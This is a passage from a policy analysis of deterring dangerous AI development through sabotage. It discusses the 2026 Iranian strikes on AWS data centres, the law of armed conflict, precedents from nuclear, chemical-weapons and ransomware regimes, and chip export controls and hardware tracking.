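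The calculation treats sites as independent, which understates the effect of sabotage if they share a power grid or a software supplier. It also assumes that a developer can use whichever sites survive, which understates the effect too, because a large training run needs fast connections between sites.

### The case that commercial targets are easy to hit

Commercial competition strengthens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that firms would fall behind if they stopped to fix their lax security. A national programme could stop for six months to improve its security if its government thought its lead was safe, but a private firm that did so might lose customers to another firm in the same city. Each firm may therefore hope that a competitor will be attacked instead.

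Computing is also spread unevenly across data centres. If the processors at Project Rainier in Indiana are comparable to H100s, one successful attack there could remove capacity equal to two-fifths of all the computing that Anthropic used in December 2025, which would matter much more than losing five small sites.

Disrupting supply chains could affect every developer at once. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the best AI hardware for months or years. This would be no harder with fifty developers than with two, since they depend on the same few chipmakers. But existing chips would keep running, so a blockade would be much better at preventing a future project than at stopping one that already has its chips. For example, if OpenAI kept quadrupling its capacity every year, a six-month interruption would leave it with half the computing it had expected at the end of the period,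 but no less than it had at the start.

MIRI expects sabotage only to slow projects down, and it disagrees with MAIM's proponents mainly about whether delay is enough to deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that extra costs can push a developer towards less risky methods, which may apply better to private firms than to determined states. A company that expected to lose an expensive data centre might give up a reckless project even if it could eventually finish it, because investors, insurers and customers would also object. But the company would have to believe that it would be a target, and an attacker with a dozen firms to choose from may not have made that clear.

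### Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026

The first real test of commercial data centres as military targets came in a war that was not about AI development. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS data centre damaged it.

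Iranian drones have struck three Amazon data centres. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (extremely large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes took two offline. Customers lost basic services such as computing, storage and databases. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 services in the region were affected.

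At first Amazon said only that "objects" had hit its buildings and caused sparks and fire. Late on 2 March it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites. Its statement, in Fortune (2026), described structural damage and disrupted power, and water used to fight the fires did further harm. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

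Iran's state-controlled Fars News Agency said the attack on Amazon's Bahrain facility was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. The American armed forces use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but they have not said whether the strikes affected their operations. This evidence does not support the claim in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* that the attacks knocked American warfighting capabilities offline.

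An unsigned account, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), reports that services were still disrupted on 11 March and that the affected systems supported banks, payments and ride-hailing. Drones disrupted service in Bahrain again later that month. On 24 March, Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that Amazon was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere.

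The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on vulnerability. A state with no leading AI firm used drones to disable most of an American company's zones in the UAE, a third country. The strikes also show why it can be wrong to treat sites as independent. Amazon had designed its zones so that a fire or power cut would be unlikely to affect two at once, but one wave of drones could reach both.

Iran's attacks in the Gulf are much weaker evidence about stopping a frontier project. There is no public report of a frontier model being trained at the damaged sites, and Iran did not demand that any company stop training one. Iran was also already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one over AI. And the Gulf is within easy reach of Iranian drones, unlike the largest American training sites, which are in places such as Indiana and Texas.

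It is unclear whether a training project would have recovered faster or slower than Amazon's customers did. A bank that keeps copies of its data abroad can move to another data centre quite quickly, whereas a training run that uses 145,000 connected chips needs another site with that much spare capacity. But a bank's customers notice within minutes if payments fail, while a developer can pause a training run for a month without harming anyone outside the company.

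### The harm to everyone else

The banks and taxi companies in the Gulf had no part in the war, but they shared buildings with whatever Iran meant to hit. An attack on a large cloud site elsewhere could also affect hospitals, government offices and firms in dozens of countries. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies that serve such customers, attacking a rented site might harm other countries whose support the attacker would want later.

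Some of the newest AI data centres serve one developer, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need 8% of the computing OpenAI used in December 2025. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of OpenAI's chips, the company could in principle stop serving customers and do such a run on the remaining chips, provided enough of them had fast connections. A run that needed five times as many chips would take up 42% of the original total and be easier to stop.

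If an attacker can't distinguish a company's dangerous project from its ordinary services, the company decides which of them to sacrifice. It could not cut off customers for long, because their payments fund its research. But customers might suffer for months before the dangerous project slowed down.

Covert tampering avoids much of the harm to bystanders because the attacker can aim it at one model. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of computers outside Natanz but did little damage there because it acted only on equipment arranged in a particular way. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of an AI firm's project to be that selective, and would have to gather it again for every other firm. With more developers, governments may be tempted to use cruder attacks that need less preparation and hurt more bystanders.

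### What the law protects

International law limits both when a state may use force and what it may attack once fighting has begun. The United Nations Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Under current law, training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a rival would struggle to show that a commercial training run met even this standard.

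Once an armed conflict exists, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) protects civilian objects. A building is a lawful target only if both of these are true:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

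The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most governments treat its basic rules as binding on everyone. A commercial data centre can lose its protection if armed forces use it for operations. Iran alleged roughly this about a site in Bahrain, but has not published evidence of how the site was used. Owning many data centres that work for the military does not make every one a target.

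A training site is a harder case because its model might one day provide an enormous military advantage, and the word "purpose" covers intended future use. But the attacker would have to show more than a general possibility that the model would be useful in war, because under the protocol, objects normally used by civilians are presumed civilian in cases of doubt.

Even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. An uncertain delay to a future system is hard to call concrete and direct, especially if another firm could take the lead. An attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage must also pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. These rules favour targeted cyber operations over missiles, though governments disagree about whether temporarily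 disabling a computer system counts as an attack under them.

This makes the threat less credible, though Iran's strikes show that an attack is still possible. A government that worries about its allies' reaction may hesitate to bomb a building that supports hospitals, and a company could exploit this by putting its most dangerous project alongside its most useful services.

### American options against a Chinese project

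Most analyses of MAIM imagine China sabotaging an American company. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the reverse. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, asks what each country might do if AGI were close or already existed. He makes no judgement about whether that will happen.

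Stokes considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one alone has it, and both have it. A country that falls behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He calls bombs and missiles the final and most dangerous option, according to TechRadar. He also discusses preventive strikes before China achieves AGI.

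His formal recommendations are more cautious than this list of options. He wants the United States to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, track the inputs to AGI, and set up talks on AGI with China and American allies. At an event on 3 September, he said agencies such as the Defense Department should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

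Some coverage blurred the difference between studying sabotage and advocating it. Wilkins quotes Stokes as saying a lagging country "could" try sabotage, while TechRadar introduces the same passage as advice that the United States "should" follow. Both also report that he treats AGI as inevitable, although CNAS presents it as an assumption.

Critics objected to planning for strikes at all. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that hitting Chinese data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that governments could go on to label any country's chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat.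 A Chinese state newspaper has its own reasons to object, but the same objection would apply to a Chinese plan to bomb data centres in Indiana.

Stokes also argues that achieving AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into useful and affordable applications. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley's, does not treat it as the guiding aim. If dominance is uncertain and a Chinese firm may not be seeking AGI, American planners would find a preventive strike harder to justify.

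It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too vague a threshold for a threat of sabotage to shape a rival's behaviour, and CNAS itself warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. The United States would then have to choose among about a dozen Chinese developers without knowing which was closest to AGI. Moonshot or Alibaba could not learn from public accounts of the debate what work it would have to stop to avoid being targeted.

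## How have other security regimes covered many actors?

Since 1945, governments have had to restrain many dangerous actors, including a growing group of nuclear states, thousands of chemical plants, smugglers of weapons technology and gangs of criminal hackers. They have used threats against some of these and relied on inspections, national laws or police work for others.

### Nuclear deterrence among three powers

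Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945, although India and Pakistan have fought each other several times since both tested bombs in 1998. Nuclear deterrence has therefore survived the arrival of new nuclear states. For most of that time, however, the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals were far larger than all the others. China's growing arsenal is changing this. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

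Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal numbers, but three may not be. Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, and suppose each state wants to match the other two combined:

U ≥ R + C, R ≥ U + C, C ≥ U + R

Adding the three conditions gives

U + R + C ≥ 2(U + R + C)

which is impossible unless all three arsenals are zero. Real demands are less extreme, but they also conflict. Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once* relays an analysis by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. They argue that Washington cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, while Moscow and Beijing will not accept a combined total below the American one. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit in the last US–Russian treaty, would leave the United States facing 3,100.

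A state that only wants to be able to retaliate has an easier task. Suppose it needs 100 surviving warheads to deter each rival and expects a quarter of its arsenal to survive a surprise attack. It then needs 400 warheads to deter one rival and 800 to deter two. If it keeps its weapons on submarines that nobody can find, a rival building more missiles hardly changes these numbers.

American strategy requires more than this. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that the United States also plans to limit damage to itself by destroying enemy nuclear forces, and considers differences in strategy among the three powers a key factor in the balance. China has built at least 300 new missile silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 600 American warheads, and Russia could not be sure that they were meant for China. *US Strategy and Force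 Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (Atlantic Council, 2023) predicted that the United States would face pressure to add 1,000 to 2,000 warheads from its reserves, and that Russia and China would face pressure to respond.

Strategists disagree about how bad this will be. *WMD*, a chapter from the US National Defense University Press, expects a new arms race and less stable crises, though perhaps also a new kind of arms control. Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, thinks the race may be extremely hard to stop. Reif (2026), in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, is more cautious, arguing that nobody can tell whether the current American force is large enough without knowing more about China's plans and all three countries' aims. He thinks Washington should seek arms control now because a build-up would give it no bargaining power in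 the near term. According to the Center for Global Security Research, the United States had not changed its forces in response to China's expansion as of January 2026. The three-way race was therefore still partly a forecast.

Nuclear deterrence tolerates a state that merely has the weapons, so the debates over stopping China's nuclear programme are a closer precedent for MAIM. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it, and he showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The United States opposed the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Both superpowers feared a Chinese arsenal, but neither would risk attacking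 alone, much as the volunteer's dilemma predicts for MAIM's most dangerous measures.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. From about 1987 he and his suppliers sold designs and equipment, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings for a nuclear warhead.

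The network divided its work among several countries. A middleman in Dubai placed orders, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and engineers and traders in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. Many of the parts could have been for the oil industry, and the paperwork gave false destinations, so each supplier's government saw only one ordinary-looking transaction. A developer that split a training run among several cloud companies would exploit the same weakness.

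Nuclear deterrence did not deter the people in A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, because American missiles threatened governments that might start a war, and a trader in Dubai had no reason to fear them. The obvious government to press was Pakistan's, but the United States wanted its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda after 2001. How much Pakistan's leaders knew about the network is still in dispute. The government said that Khan had acted alone, while Khan later claimed that the army had known about shipments to North Korea.

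Intelligence work and the seizure of a shipment ended the business about 16 years after the first sale. American and British agencies had recruited sources inside the network, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him in person.

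The network shows how private trade can spread a state's technology without a clear government decision that anyone could deter. It is less useful as a guide to detecting such trade in AI, because centrifuges are bulky and a buyer needs many of them. Libya still lacked thousands of working centrifuges when it gave up its program, and so had not enriched any uranium. Someone who stole a model's weights could sell them without shipping anything physical, and a buyer with enough chips could use them immediately.

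### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most developed system for policing a private industry on behalf of other countries. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Each state must pass laws that apply the ban to its people and companies.

Companies report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the timetable. The government declares the past year's relevant chemical activity within 90 days of the year's end. It declares planned activity at least 90 days before the year begins for the most dangerous chemicals, and at least 60 days before for the others. OPCW inspectors then visit a sample of the plants.

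The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making weapons. A plant must generally be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

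| Type of site | Why it matters | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Handles chemical weapons agents or close precursors, in small amounts for permitted research or protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Makes or uses precursors with limited commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Makes chemicals that industry uses in bulk but armies have also used | 10 |
| Other organic chemical plants | Has equipment that could make weapons | 130 |

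The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW used to carry out more, but it cut its programme during the pandemic. In 2015 it was carrying out 241 industry inspections a year, and more than 80 member states had plants covered by the system, according to a statement published in Diplomat Magazine. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though its director-general warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. The UK government supports a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

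Inspections on this scale are a weak deterrent by themselves. If there were 4,000 plants in the last category and inspectors chose among them at random, each plant would be inspected about once every 31 years on average, and a plant that cheated for one year would have a 3% chance of being inspected that year. Declarations make cheating harder because a company that cheats must lie to its own government, in a country where making chemical weapons is a serious crime. Importing and exporting states also both report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so a discrepancy can reveal a false figure.

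The convention has a strong record on its main aim. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. Its routine inspectors have never, as far as is publicly known, caught a commercial plant making chemical weapons. That could be because companies complied, or because the inspectors missed the few that did not.

The known failures involve governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but inspectors identified 26 problems with its declaration, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. In January 2026, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chemical cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. This took them more than nine years, and they got access to Syrian territory and documents only after the Assad government fell.

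The new Syrian government has cooperated much more, but inspectors still had trouble. They had asked it to leave 75 suspicious cylinders in place at a military base near Aleppo. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had taken them to a scrapyard in December and destroyed them. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports that Syria added undeclared sites, materials and munitions to its declaration on 15 June, although 19 of the 26 problems remained unresolved two weeks later. Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* reports that the OPCW's executive council approved plans in July to destroy some of the newly declared stock.

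The OPCW has less power to act outside Syria. Its experts confirmed the riot-control agent CS in samples from Ukrainian battlefields, where the convention forbids its use as a weapon, but they have no general mandate to say who used it. When chemical attacks were alleged in Sudan, the director-general said his staff had no authority to start an investigation on their own initiative. A member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member's territory, but none had done so by 2025.

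Five European governments concluded in February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the convention's schedules. The director-general replied that the ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, whether or not it is listed. For almost 30 years, the convention has combined this broad ban, which covers new chemicals, with a precise list that inspectors use to decide where to go. Red lines for AI research could also combine the two, although critics often assume that a line must be either broad or precise.

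A chemical company gives up very little by complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a pesticide maker has no commercial need for nerve gas. The American chemical industry supported the convention. An AI developer's best product may also be its most dangerous model, and frontier developers would lose a large part of their business if a similar treaty stopped them from training better models. Inspectors can also test a chemical sample against a known formula, while the tests for dangerous AI capabilities change from year to year.

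### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded to the Khan affair within three months by adopting Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws against people and companies helping terrorists or other non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard dangerous materials and control exports and borders, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) summarises. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members, including states that never joined the relevant treaties. Pakistan, which has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, passed an export-control law that September.

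A government that didn't know about a smuggler may have an excuse under the general duty of due diligence, but it has no excuse under Resolution 1540 for lacking a law against smuggling.

More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have reported to the 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution. The committee enters each country's laws in a standard table, but its *1540 Matrices* explains that the tables are not a judgment of whether a state complies. A country's table could therefore list laws that its customs officers do not enforce. The committee has a small group of experts and no inspectors. In November 2025 its chair told the Security Council, in a statement published by the United Nations, that members had made significant progress but had not yet fully implemented the resolution, more than 21 years after its adoption. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032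 and, according to the United Nations (2022), wants the next full review before December 2027.

No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, but this is little evidence that the resolution works, because none had done so before it was adopted in 2004 either. The resolution did not prevent chemical attacks by the Islamic State group. OPCW investigators found that the group had used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Syria had a legal duty to stop such groups, but its government did not control the territory where the group operated.

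The main states that host frontier AI developers have the capacity to act, but their willingness is the bigger problem. The Council could adopt the resolution unanimously because every government wants to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, whereas governments want their own AI companies to succeed. The resolution is a better model for preventing criminals from misusing AI, because states' interests are closer on that issue, although customs officers cannot stop people from downloading models from abroad.

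### Ransomware groups and the states that shelter them

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's files or steal data, then demand payment. The groups that write it often lend it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. Many leading members live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens and for years mostly left these groups alone if they avoided Russian victims. Other governments have therefore tried to influence the groups by pressing Russia, just as a state would have to press a rival's government to influence an AI developer there.

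In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. After hackers attacked customers of the software company Kaseya the next month, Biden warned that the United States would act if Russia did not. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, the group responsible, and said it had done so at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and its talks with the United States soon collapsed.

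FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, counts ransomware incidents reported by banks and other financial firms. Reported incidents fell from 1,403 in 2021 to 1,206 in 2022, but rose to a record 1,512 the next year. Pressure on Moscow may have contributed to the dip. The war in Ukraine is an equally plausible cause, because it split groups with Russian and Ukrainian members and made some victims afraid that paying a ransom would violate sanctions.

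Western police then went after the groups directly. American authorities disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and, with British help, LockBit two months later. Of the 267 ransomware variants that FinCEN identified, these groups' variants brought in the most money, nearly $650 million combined between 2022 and 2024. Reported payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while reported incidents fell by only 2%, to 1,476.

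FinCEN's count leaves out many victims who refused to pay, since they had no payment for a bank to report. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also counts the attacks that ransomware groups claim. These claims rose by 50% in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments that year, almost the same as its first estimate for 2024, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Criminals may exaggerate their claims, but both sets of figures suggest that governments and victims have made ransomware less profitable without making it rarer.

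Russia's response has been selective. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study by a company that sells intelligence on hackers, argues that since 2023 Moscow has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered ransom payments. About a week later, Russian investigators said they had detained nearly 100 people linked to Cryptex and a related payment system, and seized $16 million in roubles.

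By contrast, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of the Trickbot gang whom Germany had named as wanted. Trickbot is closely linked to the Conti ransomware group, and in leaked chats, senior members of these groups discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence. Recorded Future concludes that Russia protects criminals who are useful to it and sacrifices those who become embarrassing. It treats the arrests and leaks as indications of this rather than proof, and some of the evidence comes from criminals talking about each other.

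If AI host states behaved the same way, they would give up small or troublesome developers under foreign pressure and protect the leading ones. A regime meant to prevent a bid for dominance would need the opposite. Washington also has far more at stake in OpenAI or Google than Moscow has in a criminal gang. In other respects, AI companies are easier to pressure. A ransomware group can change its name and rent new servers within days, whereas a frontier developer has large data centres, publicly known managers and foreign customers it could lose.

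### Threats, materials and national laws

| Case | Threats against states | Control of materials or money | States policing people and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | No nuclear use in war since 1945, but new states still acquired weapons | Scarce enriched uranium and plutonium slow newcomers | Rarely relevant, because governments own the weapons |
| Khan network | Little effect on the traders | A seized cargo helped to expose the network | Several governments missed it for about 16 years |
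| Chemical weapons | Governments that cheat have faced limited consequences | Declarations track the most useful chemicals | Routine in dozens of countries |
| Resolution 1540 | No automatic penalty for failing to comply | Requires guards, border checks and export controls | Most states have reported, but enforcement is uneven |
| Ransomware | At most a brief improvement | Disrupted groups and refusals to pay reduced income per attack | Russia acts mainly against those it can spare |

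Threats have worked best at deterring a few governments from an act everyone would recognise, such as a nuclear attack. They have worked much less well at stopping governments from acquiring weapons or at making governments control private groups. MAIM would use threats for both of these harder purposes.

Controls on materials can work even against people nobody can threaten, if the material is scarce and hard to replace. Libya had money but could not buy a quick substitute for thousands of centrifuges. Ransomware gangs can easily replace their software and servers but cannot do without money, so the most effective pressure on them has been financial.

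The Chemical Weapons Convention covers by far the most companies, with little coercion. Its members do most of the enforcement themselves because a ban on nerve gas costs their industries almost nothing. Pakistan and Russia had reasons to protect private actors who served their interests. Under foreign pressure, Pakistan issued a pardon and Russia made a few arrests when it suited the government. Frontier AI is closer to these two cases in the most important respect, because the host state expects to gain from the activity its rivals want it to stop.

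## Which arrangements could cover many developers?

An arrangement that covers many developers needs someone willing to enforce it. Host states have mostly protected their leading AI firms, so the main proposals also rely on other enforcers, such as the countries that supply chips, an international body that holds the chips itself, or a coalition of treaty members.

| Design | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | What they must verify | Main cost | How it fails |
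|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Developers without permission to buy or rent many chips | Supplier countries, chiefly the United States | Where chips are and who uses them | Lost sales and angry customers | Smuggling, rental, rival suppliers, better algorithms |
| Concentration by agreement | Everyone at the frontier | A joint body and its member states | That few chips remain outside the shared sites | Firms lose their independence | A state seizes a site, or a faction captures the body |
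| Treaty with an early red line | Every owner of more than 16 H100s | Member states | Chips, training and some research | Most further progress at the frontier | Cheating, and states that never join |
| Layered regime | States, firms and individuals, by different means | Rivals, host states and suppliers | Different facts for each group | Many institutions to build and coordinate | Host states spare their own leading firms |

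### Control of chips

Chip controls work by denying developers the chips they would need to cross a red line, whatever their intentions and whether or not anyone has identified them. The supply chain depends on a handful of firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines print the finest features on advanced chips. But the American government, which imposes most of the controls, wants OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have plenty of chips. Its controls therefore restrain foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, rather than the firms closest to a dangerous capability.

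The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The Commerce Department's November 2026 licensing rule for rented computing addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or the other restricted countries, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

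"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

TechCrunch estimated the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Other coverage gives a figure of 330, which fits Nvidia's newer, faster chips. By TechCrunch's estimate, a Chinese developer that rented 580 H100s for 100 days to build on a large open model would stay below the threshold.

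The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of thirteen unconnected operators could match the largest Chinese training runs to date in about 100 days, based on Epoch AI's naive estimate of the efficiency lost when training runs across separate sites. Regulators might treat the sites as linked once the company connected them, but they would have to notice first, and customer records could help with that. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters must keep evidence of how each foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must resolve any refusal to provide that evidence before going ahead.

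Smugglers avoid the licensing system. The researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that they typically import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China. He has seen shipments ranging from a few chips to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 H100s, nearly a quarter of the number in the Grok 4 example.

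American prosecutors have since alleged even larger schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Defendants that month included a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is tiny compared with the computing China already has. Even if that is true, a quantity that barely changes China's total could be enough for one secret project.

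Congress is close to requiring better chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would make companies establish where their chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that they could use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

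Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The other two would increase congressional oversight of chip exports and make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

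Signals from chips are harder to fake than paperwork. A trusted server at a known location sends a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

100 × t kilometres

away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a Malaysian server in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply down but cannot speed it up. He could keep the chip offline, though its silence would itself be suspicious, or try to extract its secret key and answer from a machine in Malaysia.

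A regime would need other facts besides location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing through hardware and its operators' records, and found that the ones an international treaty most needs are the least developed.

| Method | What it could do | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show how many chips a customer uses and for how long | In use for business purposes |
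| Workload classifiers | Recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests | Usable where the customer is not trying to hide |
| Power monitoring | Find large clusters | Usable, but cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Location signals | Show roughly where a chip is | Successfully demonstrated on H100s |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations that each chip performs | No working prototype |
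| Licence checks on the chip | Stop a chip that lacks permission to run | Proposed |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, metering would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. One proposed design puts 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, on a chip. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors to the 80 billion on an H100, an increase of 0.5%. The harder problem is making the meter withstand tampering by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Ansari thinks inspectors should settle for a meter that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.

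Supporters and opponents of tracking disagree about how it would affect American exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of Hendrycks's research centre, argues that location checks would let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales without fearing that the chips would end up in China. But buyers may be less keen on chips that send their location to the American government. Foster also plans to propose requiring every advanced chip to confirm a licence before connecting. This could control American laboratories as well as foreign ones, but whoever issued the licences could switch off much of the world's AI, and other countries would have a strong reason to make their own chips.

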